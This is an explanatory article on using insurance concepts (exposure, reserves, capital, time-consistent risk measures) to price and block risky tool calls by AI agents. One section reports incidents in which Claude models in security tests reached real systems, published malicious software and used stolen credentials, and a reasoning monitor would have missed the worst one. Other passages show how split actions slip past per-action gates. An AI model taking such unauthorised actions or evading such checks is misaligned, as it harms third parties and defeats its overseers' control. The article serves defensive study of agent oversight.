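# Insurance reserves as a model for bounding the risk from autonomous software agents

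## Premiums, reserves and capital, and how they came to be applied to software agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do things such as change a database, issue a refund or book a flight. In 2026 several researchers proposed limiting the losses such agents cause with methods taken from insurance. In these schemes a program puts a price on each consequential action before the agent takes it, deducts a cautious amount (the *reserve*) from a fixed budget, and blocks the action if too little of the budget remains to cover it. If the budget is 100 and the first two actions use 30 and 50, the agent may not take a third that needs 40. It has to do something less committing, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it.

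Exposure, premium, reserve and capital are long-established insurance terms, and part of the case for the schemes rests on them. Much of what insurers know about reserves carries over to software agents, but only if an agent's reserve does the same job as an insurer's. This section therefore explains what the terms mean in insurance before turning to agents.

### What an insurer charges and what it pays

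Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 delivery vans for one year (the numbers are invented). The van is the *exposure*, which *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016) defines as the basic unit for measuring a policy's risk and setting its price. In an example from Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations*, a family with two cars on one contract has an exposure of two. For other kinds of cover, the unit may be $1,000 of value. The choice is a convention, and the van insurer could just as well count miles driven.

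The *premium* is the price of the cover. Werner and Modlin's textbook builds on what it calls the fundamental insurance equation, under which the premium for future policies should cover the insurer's expected losses and expenses on them, plus its target profit. If each van has a 5% chance of an accident during the year, and an accident costs 3,000 on average, the expected loss is 150 per van. With another 60 for running the business and 15 for profit, the premium is 225 per van, or 225,000 for all 1,000 vans.

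Two terms of the contract determine how much of a loss the insurer pays. The *deductible* is the part the policyholder bears first. The *limit* is the most the insurer will pay, either for one loss or, as an *aggregate limit*, for all losses in the period. Suppose a policy has a deductible of 500 per accident, a limit of 10,000 per accident and an aggregate limit of 15,000, and the policyholder has accidents costing 300, 8,500 and 14,000 in one year. The insurer pays nothing for the first and 8,000 for the second. The third leaves 13,500 after the deductible, which the limit per accident reduces to 10,000, but the insurer pays only 7,000 because it has already paid 8,000 of the 15,000 aggregate limit. The policyholder bears 7,800 of the 22,800 in total losses.

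Like an agent's reserve budget, an aggregate limit runs down over a period. Once the limit is exhausted, the insurer stops paying, but the vans can keep driving. An agent that exhausts its reserve budget can take no more priced actions, even if no one has lost any money.

### Money for accidents that have already happened

An insurer collects the premium before it knows what the cover will cost, and it may not find out for years. It therefore sets a *loss reserve*. Friedland's *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* (2010) describes this as the insurer's estimate of what it owes, on the date of its accounts, for claims that occurred on or before that date and that it has not yet paid. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Loss Reserving* uses the industry terms "reported but not fully settled" and "incurred but not yet reported" for the two groups of unpaid claims. In accounts dated 31 December,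 the second group would include a December accident that the insurer first hears about in February.

The share of a year's claims costs that insurers have yet to pay at year-end varies widely by type of insurance. Friedland's figures for the whole US industry show that by the end of 2007, insurers had paid 91% of the estimated cost of that year's physical damage to cars. They had paid 1% of the estimated cost of that year's medical malpractice, and another 93% was an estimate for claims that had not yet been reported or were expected to grow.

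Loss reserves cover events that have already happened, but insurers also set aside amounts for future events. European rules, described in *Non-life insurance obligations* from EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor, require a provision for claim events that have already occurred, reported or not, and a separate premium provision for future events under contracts the insurer has already taken on. Friedland calls the word "reserves" "tricky" and lists about ten kinds that appear in North American accounts.

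Insurers most often estimate a loss reserve with the *chain-ladder method*, which projects the final cost of recent claims from how payments on older ones grew. Suppose that for claims from three earlier years, the van insurer had paid 80,000, 90,000 and 110,000 by the end of the first year and 120,000, 135,000 and 165,000 by the end of the second, and paid nothing after that. The totals are 280,000 and 420,000, so payments grew by a factor of 1.5, called the *development factor*. If the insurer has paid 100,000 on the current year's claims by the end of the year, the method predicts a final cost of 100,000 × 1.5 = 150,000, and the reserve is the remaining 50,000.

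Real claims take longer to settle, so the chain-ladder method applies a series of factors. In a worked example from Open Actuarial Textbooks, the first factor, 1.4925, raises 5,676 to 8,471 (in thousands), the second, 1.0778, raises that to 9,130, and the last, 1.001, adds almost nothing. The method assumes that the past is a guide to the future, but it doesn't require a theory of why accidents happen. Friedland explains what this assumption requires, including consistent handling of claims and a stable mix of claim types.

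The 50,000 is a central estimate, with no safety margin added. The American actuarial standard that Friedland follows defines a central estimate as an expected value over the range of reasonably possible outcomes. In 2010, Australia, Singapore, the United Kingdom and South Africa were more cautious and required insurers to hold enough to cover unpaid claims at a 75% confidence level.

### Capital, and how bad a year it has to cover

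An insurer's *capital* is its assets minus its liabilities. The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, calls it "capital and surplus" in its *Glossary of Insurance Terms*. The loss reserve is one of those liabilities. Suppose the van insurer's owners put in 40,000 at the start. The insurer took in 225,000 in premiums, spent 60,000 on running the business and paid 100,000 in claims, leaving 105,000 at the end of the year. Subtracting the reserve of 50,000 gives capital of 55,000.

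If the open claims cost 90,000, capital shrinks to 15,000 and the insurer can still pay every claimant. If they cost 120,000, the insurer is 15,000 short. If its actuary merely raises the reserve by 10,000, capital drops by 10,000 at once, but the premium, which the insurer collected long ago, does not change.

How much capital is enough depends on how bad an outcome the insurer should be able to survive, and there are two common ways of measuring that. Imagine 1,000 equally likely outcomes for the cost of the open claims, sorted from cheapest to dearest. Their average is 50,000. The 995th costs 70,000, and the last five cost 75,000, 80,000, 90,000, 105,000 and 150,000. The *value at risk* at the 99.5% level is 70,000, the smallest amount that the cost stays within with a probability of at least 99.5%. The *expected shortfall* at the same level is the average of the worst 0.5% of outcomes,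 here the last five, which comes to 100,000. For a loss $L$ and a level $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)=\inf\{x: P(L\le x)\ge\alpha\},\qquad \mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du.$$

Many papers call expected shortfall "conditional value at risk", or CVaR.

Value at risk marks the point where the worst cases begin but does not measure how bad they get. That may not matter much for vans, but it can matter a great deal for a single action by an agent. Suppose an action has one chance in 1,000 of destroying data worth 1,000,000 and otherwise causes no loss. Its expected loss is 1,000, and its expected shortfall at the 99.5% level is 200,000. Its value at risk at that level is zero, so a scheme that priced actions by value at risk would allow this one at no charge.

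Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers, shows how reserves and capital work together. Under Article 77, in EIOPA's *Calculation of technical provisions*, an insurer's technical provisions (the European term for reserves) are the sum of a *best estimate* and a *risk margin*. The best estimate is the probability-weighted average of future cash flows, discounted for time. The risk margin raises the total to the amount another insurer would require to take over the obligations, and equals the cost of holding the required capital until those obligations end. Article 101, in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, sets that capital at the one-year 99.5% value at risk of the insurer's own funds, which is enough for all but about the worst year in 200. For existing business, the capital has to cover only unexpected losses.

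In the van example, the best estimate is 50,000, ignoring interest, and the capital requirement for these claims is 70,000 − 50,000 = 20,000. (A real calculation would also include new business, market risk and other factors.) If the claims all settle within a year and capital costs 6%, the risk margin is 1,200 and the provisions are 51,200. The EU has since cut that rate to 4.75%, and member states must put the change into national law by the end of January 2027, according to a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, *EU publishes amendments to Solvency II and IRRD* (2025). The margin would then be 950, in line with the reduction of about 21% given in the Actuarial Association of Europe's *Solvency II 2020 Review* (2025). At either rate, most of the money held above the best estimate is capital rather than risk margin. The 99.5% level applies to the whole company's funds over a year, not to any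 one van or claim.

### From the firm and the year to the single action

A language model on its own produces only text. It becomes an agent when a program around it gives it access to tools, which are functions such as one that issues a refund, and runs them when the model requests it. Such a request is a *tool call*. The model writes the function's name and the details, such as an order number and an amount. The program then runs the function and returns the result, and the model continues from there. The insurance schemes for agents all depend on another program being able to block a tool call before it runs.

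Small errors in this loop can be expensive. In *Insurance for AI*, Karthik Ramakrishnan, who founded the AI insurance provider Armilla AI, gives Drabik an example in which an AI adds a zero to a $10,000 insurance claim and the resulting $100,000 figure passes through other automated systems.

Cyber insurance, the established cover for losses from software, insures a firm for a set period. The insurer assesses the firm's defences and charges a premium for the year. Researchers who model this risk worry about scarce data and about accumulation, where a single event hits many policyholders at once. The policy does not distinguish between individual actions taken by the firm's software.

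Munich Re launched the first major insurance product for AI in 2018. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021, since revised) designs liability cover for classifiers, programs that sort cases into two groups, such as mammograms that need follow-up and mammograms that do not. A classifier gives each case a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A missed breast cancer can lead to a malpractice payment of nearly $1 million, while a false alarm costs about $1,200 in further tests. A clinic that only wanted the most correct answers would flag a scan when the probability of cancer was above 50%. If every missed cancer led to such a payment, weighing the two costs would lower that threshold to about 0.12%. Not every one does, so a sensible threshold is higher, though probably still far below 50%.

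Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki therefore have the insurer choose the threshold to keep expected shortfall low and write it into the contract. In their mammography case study, a firm that maximises accuracy carries 77% more tail risk in screening than one using the risk-based threshold, and 297% more in diagnosis. Their premium follows the Solvency II pattern of a loading on expected payouts plus a charge for the capital held against bad outcomes. The contract limits payouts both per claim and in aggregate. This approach assumes that the insurer can observe and enforce the threshold, and that the data do not shift abruptly during the contract. It is a step from insuring a firm to insuring a decision rule, but the insurer fixes the rule once for the whole contract and does not price each scan as it comes in.

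In May 2026, Hao-Hsuan Chen, of the risk management and insurance department at National Chengchi University, proposed pricing each decision. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) sets out the mathematics of a layer that prices an agent's action before it happens, in place of annual liability cover that pays out afterwards. The layer prices only actions with outside consequences, such as a payment or a database write, not the model's reasoning or intermediate text. The companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), turns this into a working gate, sorts actions into seven classes and tests the gate on databases, refunds and airline bookings.

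Chen's second paper borrows the words "reserve", "exposure", "boundary" and "premium" from insurance and presents its scheme as an established actuarial method applied to software agents. Chen writes that actuaries have priced rare and costly events for more than a century by "attaching a conservative reserve to each insurable exposure" and binding that reserve against a capital budget. If insurers do work that way, their long record of practice can support the agent schemes. Otherwise, the support has to come from the schemes' own proofs and experiments. The only way to settle this is to look at how a scheme sets the reserve for an action.

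The van insurer's loss reserve is for accidents that have already happened, whereas Chen's gate deducts its reserve from the budget before the action, for a loss that may never happen. If there is no loss, the gate does not return the amount to the budget straight away. The unit is also different. The insurer covers a van for a year, while Chen's unit is "a single tool call, not an annual cover".

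## The single action as the unit of risk

An insurer can count vans because each one adds about the same expected loss, but the expected loss from a tool call varies widely. An agent repairing a database may make nine harmless calls and a tenth that overwrites every customer record. Chen's scheme therefore identifies the calls that can cause outside damage and prices each one separately, rather than charging a flat rate per call.

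### Which actions count

Chen divides the state of the world around an agent into an internal and an external part. The contract lists what belongs to the external part, such as financial ledgers, permanent databases, messages to third parties, legal commitments, security permissions and production systems (the ones a business actually runs on). An action is *side-effect-bearing* if it meets two conditions:

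- It changes the probabilities of what happens to at least one item on the list, compared with doing nothing.
- The agent cannot undo the change by itself, freely and at once, within limits on time and cost that the contract sets.

If $s^{\text{ext}}_{t+1}$ is the external state after step $t$, $a$ the action and $\varnothing$ doing nothing, the first condition is

$$P\big(s^{\text{ext}}_{t+1}\mid do(a)\big)\neq P\big(s^{\text{ext}}_{t+1}\mid do(\varnothing)\big).$$

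A *micro-exposure* is one such action treated as one insurable risk. Payments, orders, emails, database writes and code deployments all qualify.

Both conditions depend on the contract. Deleting a file is a micro-exposure if only an administrator can restore it, but not if the agent can restore it in a second. Anything the contract doesn't list has no price, so a gap in the list leaves the damage uncovered, as a gap in an insurance policy would, and also leaves the agent free to cause it.

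Each priced action needs a *safe default*, which Chen defines as the least externally committing action that keeps the same intent. For a trade, the default is a simulated trade, and for paying an invoice, it is drafting the payment for approval. The toll is the risk of the action minus the risk of its default. The contract fixes the default in advance because an operator who could choose it afterwards would pick a risky one to lower the toll.

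### Seven classes and their defaults

In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen sorts actions into seven classes. The gate takes an action's properties from the tool's technical specification rather than from the model's description of what it is doing. It runs the tests below in order and stops at the first one that applies.

| Test | Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds a third party outside the system's control | External commit | Emailing a customer | Hand the request to a human and pause |
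| Moves more money than the contract's cap | Monetary high | Large refund | Draft for human approval |
| Moves money, up to the cap | Monetary low | Coupon | The action itself |
| Overwrites or removes data for good | Destructive | Deleting a database table | Log the proposed operation |
| Overwrites or removes data reversibly | Modify write | Changing an address | Record what would change |
| Only adds data | Additive write | Inserting a row | The action itself |
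| None of the above | Read-only | Viewing an order | The action itself |

The toll is the risk of an action minus the risk of its safe default, so it is zero when the action is its own safe default. This is true of reads, additive writes and small payments, which therefore always go through. That treatment is hard to reconcile with the definition of a side effect, which covers database writes in general. A new row in a shipping table may send a truck across the country, yet it would be a micro-exposure with a toll of zero.

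The class determines only the default reserve. A $5,000 refund and a $50,000 refund can both be classed as monetary high, but the larger one gets a larger reserve. The cap stays the same however much reserve the operator holds, so an operator with a large reserve cannot have large refunds treated as small ones.

Chen puts external commitments first because they are the hardest to insure. A monetary loss has a price, but Chen writes that reversing an obligation to a third party "cannot be priced at any budget". Yet the gate sets a reserve for external commitments and lets them through when the budget is large enough. If Chen's reason for the ordering were right, the gate would have to send all of them to a human.

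Here is how the tests work on three actions.

**Changing a customer's delivery address** binds no third party and moves no money. It overwrites existing data, and the old address is recoverable, so it is a modify write. If the reserve does not fit the budget, the gate records the proposed change without applying it.

A $500 refund when the cap is $100 moves money and exceeds the cap, so it is monetary high and the agent by default drafts it for approval. This assumes that the customer is not a third party. Chen assumes the same in the refund examples but treats customers as third parties in the email examples, so a message to the same customer is an external commitment.

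If an agent working for a travel agency books a $900 flight, the booking binds an airline, so it is an external commitment regardless of the ticket price. If the agent works for the airline, the passenger is the only outsider, so the label depends on whether passengers count as third parties. Chen's paper is inconsistent on this point. Its table of examples puts flight booking under "monetary high", but its discussion of the airline test puts it under "external commit". When an action is refused, one label produces a draft, while the other pauses the agent and calls an operator.

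A computer will apply these tests the same way every time, but a person must first decide who counts as an outsider. Two careful people could decide this differently and so write different contracts for the same airline.

### The firm, the product and the episode

A firm's annual cyber policy can cover a loss even if nobody foresaw the action that caused it. But the policy cannot stop an action, and its price is little help in identifying which of the firm's agents is dangerous. An insurer could instead charge everyone who uses a given agent the same premium, which is simple but puts a hobbyist and a bank in the same risk pool.

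*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a unit of risk larger than a single action but smaller than a year. This *customer-task-trace episode* is one task that an agent performs for one customer, together with the *trace*, the record of its tool calls. It also includes the value of the task, the assets at risk, the cost of reviewing the work and the expected claim. The customer matters because the same database write may be harmless in one firm and ruinous in another. In the paper's scenarios, the average assets at risk range from $2,000, for customers who mostly look things up, to $250,000, for financial operations.

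The price of an episode nevertheless starts from single actions. Each action gets a score

$$r=\alpha\,\big(w_\beta\,\sigma(\beta)+w_\gamma\,\gamma+w_\delta\,\delta+w_\epsilon\,\epsilon\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is how irreversible the action is, $\beta$ how much it affects, $\gamma$ how uncertain the agent is, $\delta$ how its timing affects the risk and $\epsilon$ how clearly the logs would tie a loss to it. The weights $w$ vary by type of work, and $\sigma$ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1. The score of the whole trace is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average over the worst actions. A formula turns this into a probability of loss, and the assets at risk and the terms of the contract turn the probability into an expected claim.

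Xu and colleagues work through a case in which an agent repairs some date-handling code and then runs a migration, a bulk rewrite of stored data, on a live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero, and the code edit scores 0.081. The migration is hard to reverse ($\alpha=0.90$) and scores 0.90 × (0.245 + 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.225) = 0.621. The trace score combines the mean action score, 0.070, with the highest, 0.621, and comes to 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290, which gives a 22% chance of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and the premium, which includes a charge for bad outcomes, is $12,324.

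The calculation is sensitive to how many actions count as the "worst actions". It counts only the migration, but elsewhere the paper defines them as the worst 20%, which would be two of the ten actions. Averaging the migration with the code edit lowers the probability to about 13%, below the 15% at which the example's control rule would have stopped the agent.

Either way, nearly all the risk comes from one action, and the time to intervene is just before it. This favours Chen's unit, the single action, for control. For pricing, the episode has the advantage that it makes the customer explicit, although Chen's toll can also reflect the customer because it depends on the agent's whole situation when it acts.

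### What the pricing study measured

No insurer has a substantial record of settled claims for losses caused by AI agents, so Xu and colleagues tested their prices mainly on simulated episodes. They generated five sets of 5,000 episodes, covering four types of customer and four types of task. For each episode, the simulation drew a hidden probability of failure and produced a trace whose risk features were noisy versions of that probability. The true cost was the hidden probability multiplied by the average loss for that type of task. On average, a single price for the whole product missed the true cost by $17,700, while a price based on the trace missed it by $569.

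The simulation built its hidden probabilities into the traces, and the resulting estimates rank episodes almost exactly as those probabilities do (a rank correlation of 0.948). This result is therefore not evidence that real traces predict losses that well. Differences between types of task are also a simpler explanation for the single price's large error. The study estimates the expected claim at $75,200 for a financial episode, $2,900 for coding, $1,300 for web and support work and $300 for documents, or $19,900 on average. Charging everyone $19,900 overcharges the coding customer by $17,000 and undercharges the financial one by about $55,000, and these are the cross-subsidies that the paper reports. An insurer could remove them by setting one price for each of the four types of task, without reading any traces.

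The results on real traces are more modest. On 5,000 records of coding agents at work from the SWE-smith collection, the trace-based model had an AUC of 0.637 for predicting which tasks failed. Given one failed and one successful task, it would rate the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A failed coding task is also only a rough stand-in for a loss that someone could claim for.

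The dollar amounts are scenarios too. Xu and colleagues compared the size of these amounts with 31 public cases, from an $812 dispute over an airline chatbot's advice to the $2.3 billion cost of the cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a US payments company. They present their results as evidence about which policies work better, not as insurance rates. They also had an expert check the suggested labels for 300 real traces, and the expert left 295 unchanged. The expert saw the suggestions before judging them, which may have raised the level of agreement. In the audit, the reasoning behind the loss received a full "yes" in only 53.7% of cases and a "partial" in the rest.

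The study's results on control matter more for Chen's scheme. On 1,000 of the coding traces, accurate prices did not reduce large losses, because a premium moves a loss from the customer to the insurer without making it smaller. Xu and colleagues then added a rule that sends an episode to review whenever the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review, which is $80 by default for coding work. This rule cut the expected shortfall at the 95% level by 72%, to about $3,070, and sent 18.8% of episodes to review. A second rule, which intervened whenever a dangerous type of tool appeared, left a shortfall of $5,018 and affected 25.7% of episodes. A panel of AI reviewers did about as well as the first rule but flagged 51.3% of episodes.

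The study did not rerun the agents with a reviewer. It subtracts an assumed share of the loss from each episode that the rule would have sent to review, so the 72% depends on how much reviewers actually catch. Even so, the loss shrinks only if the action is blocked or checked. Chen's gate blocks actions based on the remaining budget rather than on whether a review would be worth the money, so it may refuse an action late in a run that it would have allowed at the start.

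### Why the agent needs a defined role

How many past episodes does an insurer need before prices based on traces beat a single price? The possible gain depends on how much expected costs differ among users of the same product. Suppose half of them cost 1,000 per episode and half cost 9,000. A single price of 5,000 is then off by 4,000 every time, and traces that reveal who is who would save a squared error of 16 million. Xu and colleagues call this quantity $\Delta_{\text{info}}$. Against it stands the error from estimating many prices with limited data. Their theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the improvement from $n$ episodes is at least

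$$\Delta_{\text{info}}-C\,B^2R^2\sqrt{\frac{d\log n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible claim, $d$ is the number of features that describe a trace, $R$ limits the size of those features and $C$ is a constant. For this to be positive, $n$ has to grow roughly in proportion to $B^4R^4d/\Delta_{\text{info}}^2$.

A *defined role* keeps $d$ finite by fixing the type of task, the agent's permissions and the maximum length of a trace. With 20 features per step and at most 50 steps, $d$ is at most 1,000, and doubling the maximum length roughly doubles the data needed. The size of the largest possible claim affects the data needed far more. If it rises tenfold while $\Delta_{\text{info}}$ stays the same, the insurer needs about 10,000 times as many episodes, which is a good reason to cap claim size in the contract.

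If an agent may do anything, $d$ has no upper limit. Xu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents are not insurable by themselves. They exclude open-ended exploration, self-improving loops and agents that set themselves new goals, and they suggest waiting for narrower roles, explicit caps or public arrangements.

The theorem does not quite prove this. It guarantees that pricing works inside a bounded role, given enough data, but it does not show that pricing is impossible outside one. An insurer could always compress a long trace into a few numbers, and Xu and colleagues accept that prediction may be possible in principle. Their other argument is better. A claims adjuster has to be able to check why a trace got its price, and customers have to know which activities the premium covers. Neither is possible if nobody has written down what the agent is for. The theorem also assumes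 that episodes are independent and come from a distribution that does not change, an assumption that an update to a widely used model would violate.

Pricing single actions still requires comparable histories, because Chen's toll depends on everything the agent has done so far and on what it will do next. The seven classes make the safe default easy to find but do not help estimate the loss.

### Leaks, plans and omissions

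Reading a file changes nothing on the contract's list, so its price is zero. Chen keeps a separate *read budget* for privacy review, but leaves the pricing of privacy to future work and does not claim to protect against data theft in general. Xu and colleagues multiply each action's score by its irreversibility, which is zero for reads, so an agent that opens 50,000 medical records gets the same score as one that opens a public web page. Yet when Xu and colleagues sorted 10,037 public security incidents by type of loss, allowing several types per incident, 93.1% involved the exposure of private data or secrets. Losses caused by agents may be distributed differently, but it is hard to defend a unit of risk that gives no weight to the most common type of loss in the collection.

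Some leaks would still be priced. Emailing the medical records to a stranger, for example, is an external commitment. But if the agent requested a web page and hid a patient's name in the address, the tool specification would probably describe the request as a read, so the leak might not be priced.

Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful plan. Suppose an agent creates a user account, adds it to the administrators' group and adds a rule that admits connections from outside. Together these steps give a stranger control of the system. Each step only adds data, so it is an additive write with a toll of zero. Chen's list of external items includes security permissions, but none of the tests for the seven classes checks for them.

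Chen's general definition of the toll handles this better. It compares the risk of an action with the risk of its default given the whole history, so if the plan can cause a loss of 90,000, the toll on the step that completes it can include that loss even if the earlier steps were free. The classification loses this advantage because it treats every additive write as its own default. Chen also proposes a simpler charge based on a running total of exposure. It assumes that earlier actions matter only through that total and through outside circumstances. Where the order of the steps matters, Chen acknowledges that an adversary can arrange them to lower the charge. Splitting one large refund into many small ones exploits a related gap.

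Scoring the whole episode takes in the full plan, but it may not remedy this problem if the score is built from the scores of single actions. The trace score of Xu and colleagues is built this way, so steps with low scores produce a trace with a low score. Their tests suggest that this method loses useful information. A neural network that read the sequence of tool calls predicted failed coding tasks with an AUC of 0.676, somewhat better than their model did.

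Omissions are even harder to price because there is no action to attach a price to. An agent that fails to renew a company's domain name may take its website offline without creating any micro-exposure. Professional liability insurance, often called "errors and omissions" insurance, routinely covers such failures. Chen's refund simulation counts legitimate refunds that the system denies as losses, since otherwise a gate that blocked everything would look perfect. That is a sensible way to judge the gate, but it doesn't price an agent's failure to act.

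The default that is meant to be safe can carry more risk than the action. Suppose an agent wants to send customers a product recall notice on a Friday evening. Sending it carries a risk of 2,000, for example because of a mistake in the text. Leaving it for a manager who returns on Monday carries a risk of 50,000. The toll is the difference, −48,000, and Chen deducts nothing from the budget for a negative toll, so the notice should go out even if the budget is empty. This works only if the estimate includes the risk of waiting. Xu and colleagues found the same problem in a small test on customer-service tasks, where some agents failed because the rules kept them from acting, so a trace with few actions could be a sign of trouble.

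### When the contract is wrong about what is outside

The tests for the seven classes also assume that the contract correctly describes where an action takes effect. Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 show how this assumption can fail. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models were taking part in security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models gained access to real third-party systems. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs, and the fourth came to light in August. In the most serious incident, a model published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed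 it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real company's database.

Suppose Chen's gate had been running, with a contract written for the exercise. The contract would have described every machine within reach as part of the simulation, so there would have been no third party to bind. Uploading software to a simulated repository would have counted as an additive write, with a toll of zero, because it only adds data. In reality the upload reached strangers and was an external commitment, so the damage would have spread without reducing the reserve budget.

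Chen's gate would have had one advantage, because it ignores the model's reasoning and so can't be misled by it. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased against evidence that the systems were real, and that the models had acted recklessly. It also found that a new monitor, which reads the models' reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the reasoning that nothing was real. But the gate relies on the contract, and the people writing it would have believed the exercise was sealed off. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with its testing partner.

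The surroundings were described incorrectly, and a correct description would have changed the result. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The model had internet access by design in that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A contract for the test could have classed actions on outside systems as external from the start.

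A cautious contract would treat every network connection as external until the gate itself had checked the destination. In the four incidents Anthropic disclosed, this rule would probably have exhausted the budget or brought in a human before much damage occurred. It would also repeatedly interrupt a properly isolated exercise, and the runs in those incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

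## Pricing an action and setting its reserve

Once the contract has settled which actions need a price, someone has to work out what the price is. Suppose an agent is about to pay an invoice, and its safe default is to draft the payment for a human to approve. If it pays, there is a 10% chance that the invoice is fraudulent and the firm loses 1,350. If it drafts, there is a 20% chance that nobody approves the payment in time and the firm owes a late fee of 100. (All the invoice figures are invented.)

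In Chen's scheme, the toll takes four steps:

1. Estimate the distribution of the total loss by the end of the run if the agent pays.
2. Estimate the same distribution if it drafts the payment.
3. Apply one risk measure to both distributions.
4. Subtract the result for drafting from the result for paying.

If the risk measure is the plain average, the toll is 135 − 20 = 115. With a more cautious measure, explained below, it is 251 − 21 = 230. In symbols,

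$$c_t(a)=\rho_t\big(L^{do(a),\,\pi^+}\big)-\rho_t\big(L^{do(a^0),\,\pi^+}\big),$$

where $L$ is the total loss, $a$ the action, $a^0$ its safe default, $\pi^+$ the policy assumed for the agent's later steps, and $\rho_t$ the risk measure given everything known at time $t$.

The notation $do(a)$ means forcing the action rather than observing it. In the past the agent probably paid the invoices that looked sound and held back the odd ones, so the fraud rate among paid invoices would understate the risk of paying this one. Chen lists three ways to obtain the distributions: running both actions in a sandbox, building a causal model of the environment, or estimating from logs of past runs.

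Multiplying separate estimates of the chance of harm, its severity and its reach can understate the expected loss. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, warn that an attack raises all three at once. In their simulation, which uses illustrative parameters, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages.

Tolls are also hard to check. An insurer eventually learns what its open claims cost, but the firm can only either pay an invoice or draft the payment, so outside a sandbox it never sees the loss from the option it didn't choose.

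### Five choices behind one number

The toll is well defined only after the contract has fixed five things. Changing any one of them changes the toll on the invoice, which starts at 230:

| What the contract fixes | A different choice | New toll |
|---|---|---|
| Safe default | Hold the invoice and certainly owe the late fee | 151 |
| Later policy | The agent checks its payments and prevents half of the fraud losses | 113 |
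| Risk measure | The plain average | 115 |
| Underwriting boundary | Include an earlier payment of 1,350 that is fraudulent whenever this one is | 598 |
| World models | Assume that fraud is twice as common | 431 |

Chen does not claim that this is the only correct way to divide a run's risk among its actions, even with all five fixed. A Shapley calculation, which averages an action's contribution over every possible order of the actions, is also admissible and would generally give different numbers.

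The same action may have different tolls under different contracts, just as two insurers may quote different premiums for the same van. This is not a defect in itself, but a toll of 230 under one contract may represent a very different risk from a toll of 230 under another. Anyone comparing two agents by their tolls has to check the contracts first.

### Why today's price must agree with tomorrow's

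An insurer that sells annual cover usually sets the premium once. Chen's gate prices actions again and again during a run, so a later price can contradict an earlier one. Chen therefore requires *time consistency*. If plan X is no riskier than plan Y in every situation that could arise at the next step, then X must be no riskier than Y now:

$$\rho_{t+1}(X)\le\rho_{t+1}(Y)\ \text{in every state}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\rho_t(X)\le\rho_t(Y).$$

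Expected shortfall fails this test. Suppose an agent has two plans for moving customer records to a new system. Halfway through, it will learn whether it is in state A or state B, which are equally likely. Each state has two equally likely possible losses.

| Plan | Losses in state A | Losses in state B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 or 10 | 0 or 0 |
| Y | 11 or 0 | 1 or 0 |

At the 50% level, expected shortfall is the average of the worse half of the outcomes. Halfway through, Y is worse in both states, with 11 against 10 in state A and 1 against 0 in state B. At the start, however, X is worse. The worse half of its four outcomes is 10 and 10, averaging 10, while Y's is 11 and 1, averaging 6. A gate with a budget of 8 would refuse X and approve Y at the start, even though Y would be the riskier plan by the same measure halfway through, whichever state occurred.

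Applying one measure afresh at every stage is a natural mistake. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) gives an example in which this approach fails, although it also calls the approach "eminently sensible". Value at risk also fails, according to *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016), although it satisfies some weaker consistency conditions.

The remedy is to work backwards by pricing each plan at the halfway point and then applying the measure to those prices. The halfway prices are 10 and 0 for X, and 11 and 1 for Y. Taking the worse half gives 10 for X and 11 for Y, so Y is now riskier at both dates. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) proves that a measure is time-consistent exactly when its values satisfy this backward calculation.

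Working backwards from the last stage can make prices far more cautious over a long run, even at a level that seems mild for one step. Expected shortfall at the 50% level is the average of the worst half of outcomes. When each stage has two equally likely branches, the worst half is the worse branch, so applying the measure at each of ten stages gives the single worst of 1,024 outcomes.

Xu and colleagues do use expected shortfall. Their premium for an episode is

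$$P=(1+\theta)\,\mathbb{E}[L]+\lambda\,\mathrm{ES}_{95\%}(L),$$

where $\theta$ is a loading on the expected claim and $\lambda$ a charge for bad outcomes. The worst 5% of outcomes for the paid invoice all cost 1,350, so with $\theta=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.1$ the premium is 162 + 135 = 297. Their $L$ is only the insurer's share, so a deductible of 500 would reduce the 1,350 to 850. Expected shortfall is a reasonable choice for a premium that the insurer sets once per episode, since no later premium can contradict it. A gate that reprices at every step needs something else.

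### The entropic measure

Chen's reference choice is the *entropic risk measure*,

$$\rho(L)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma L}\big],$$

where $\gamma>0$ sets the degree of caution. The exponential gives large losses more than proportional weight.

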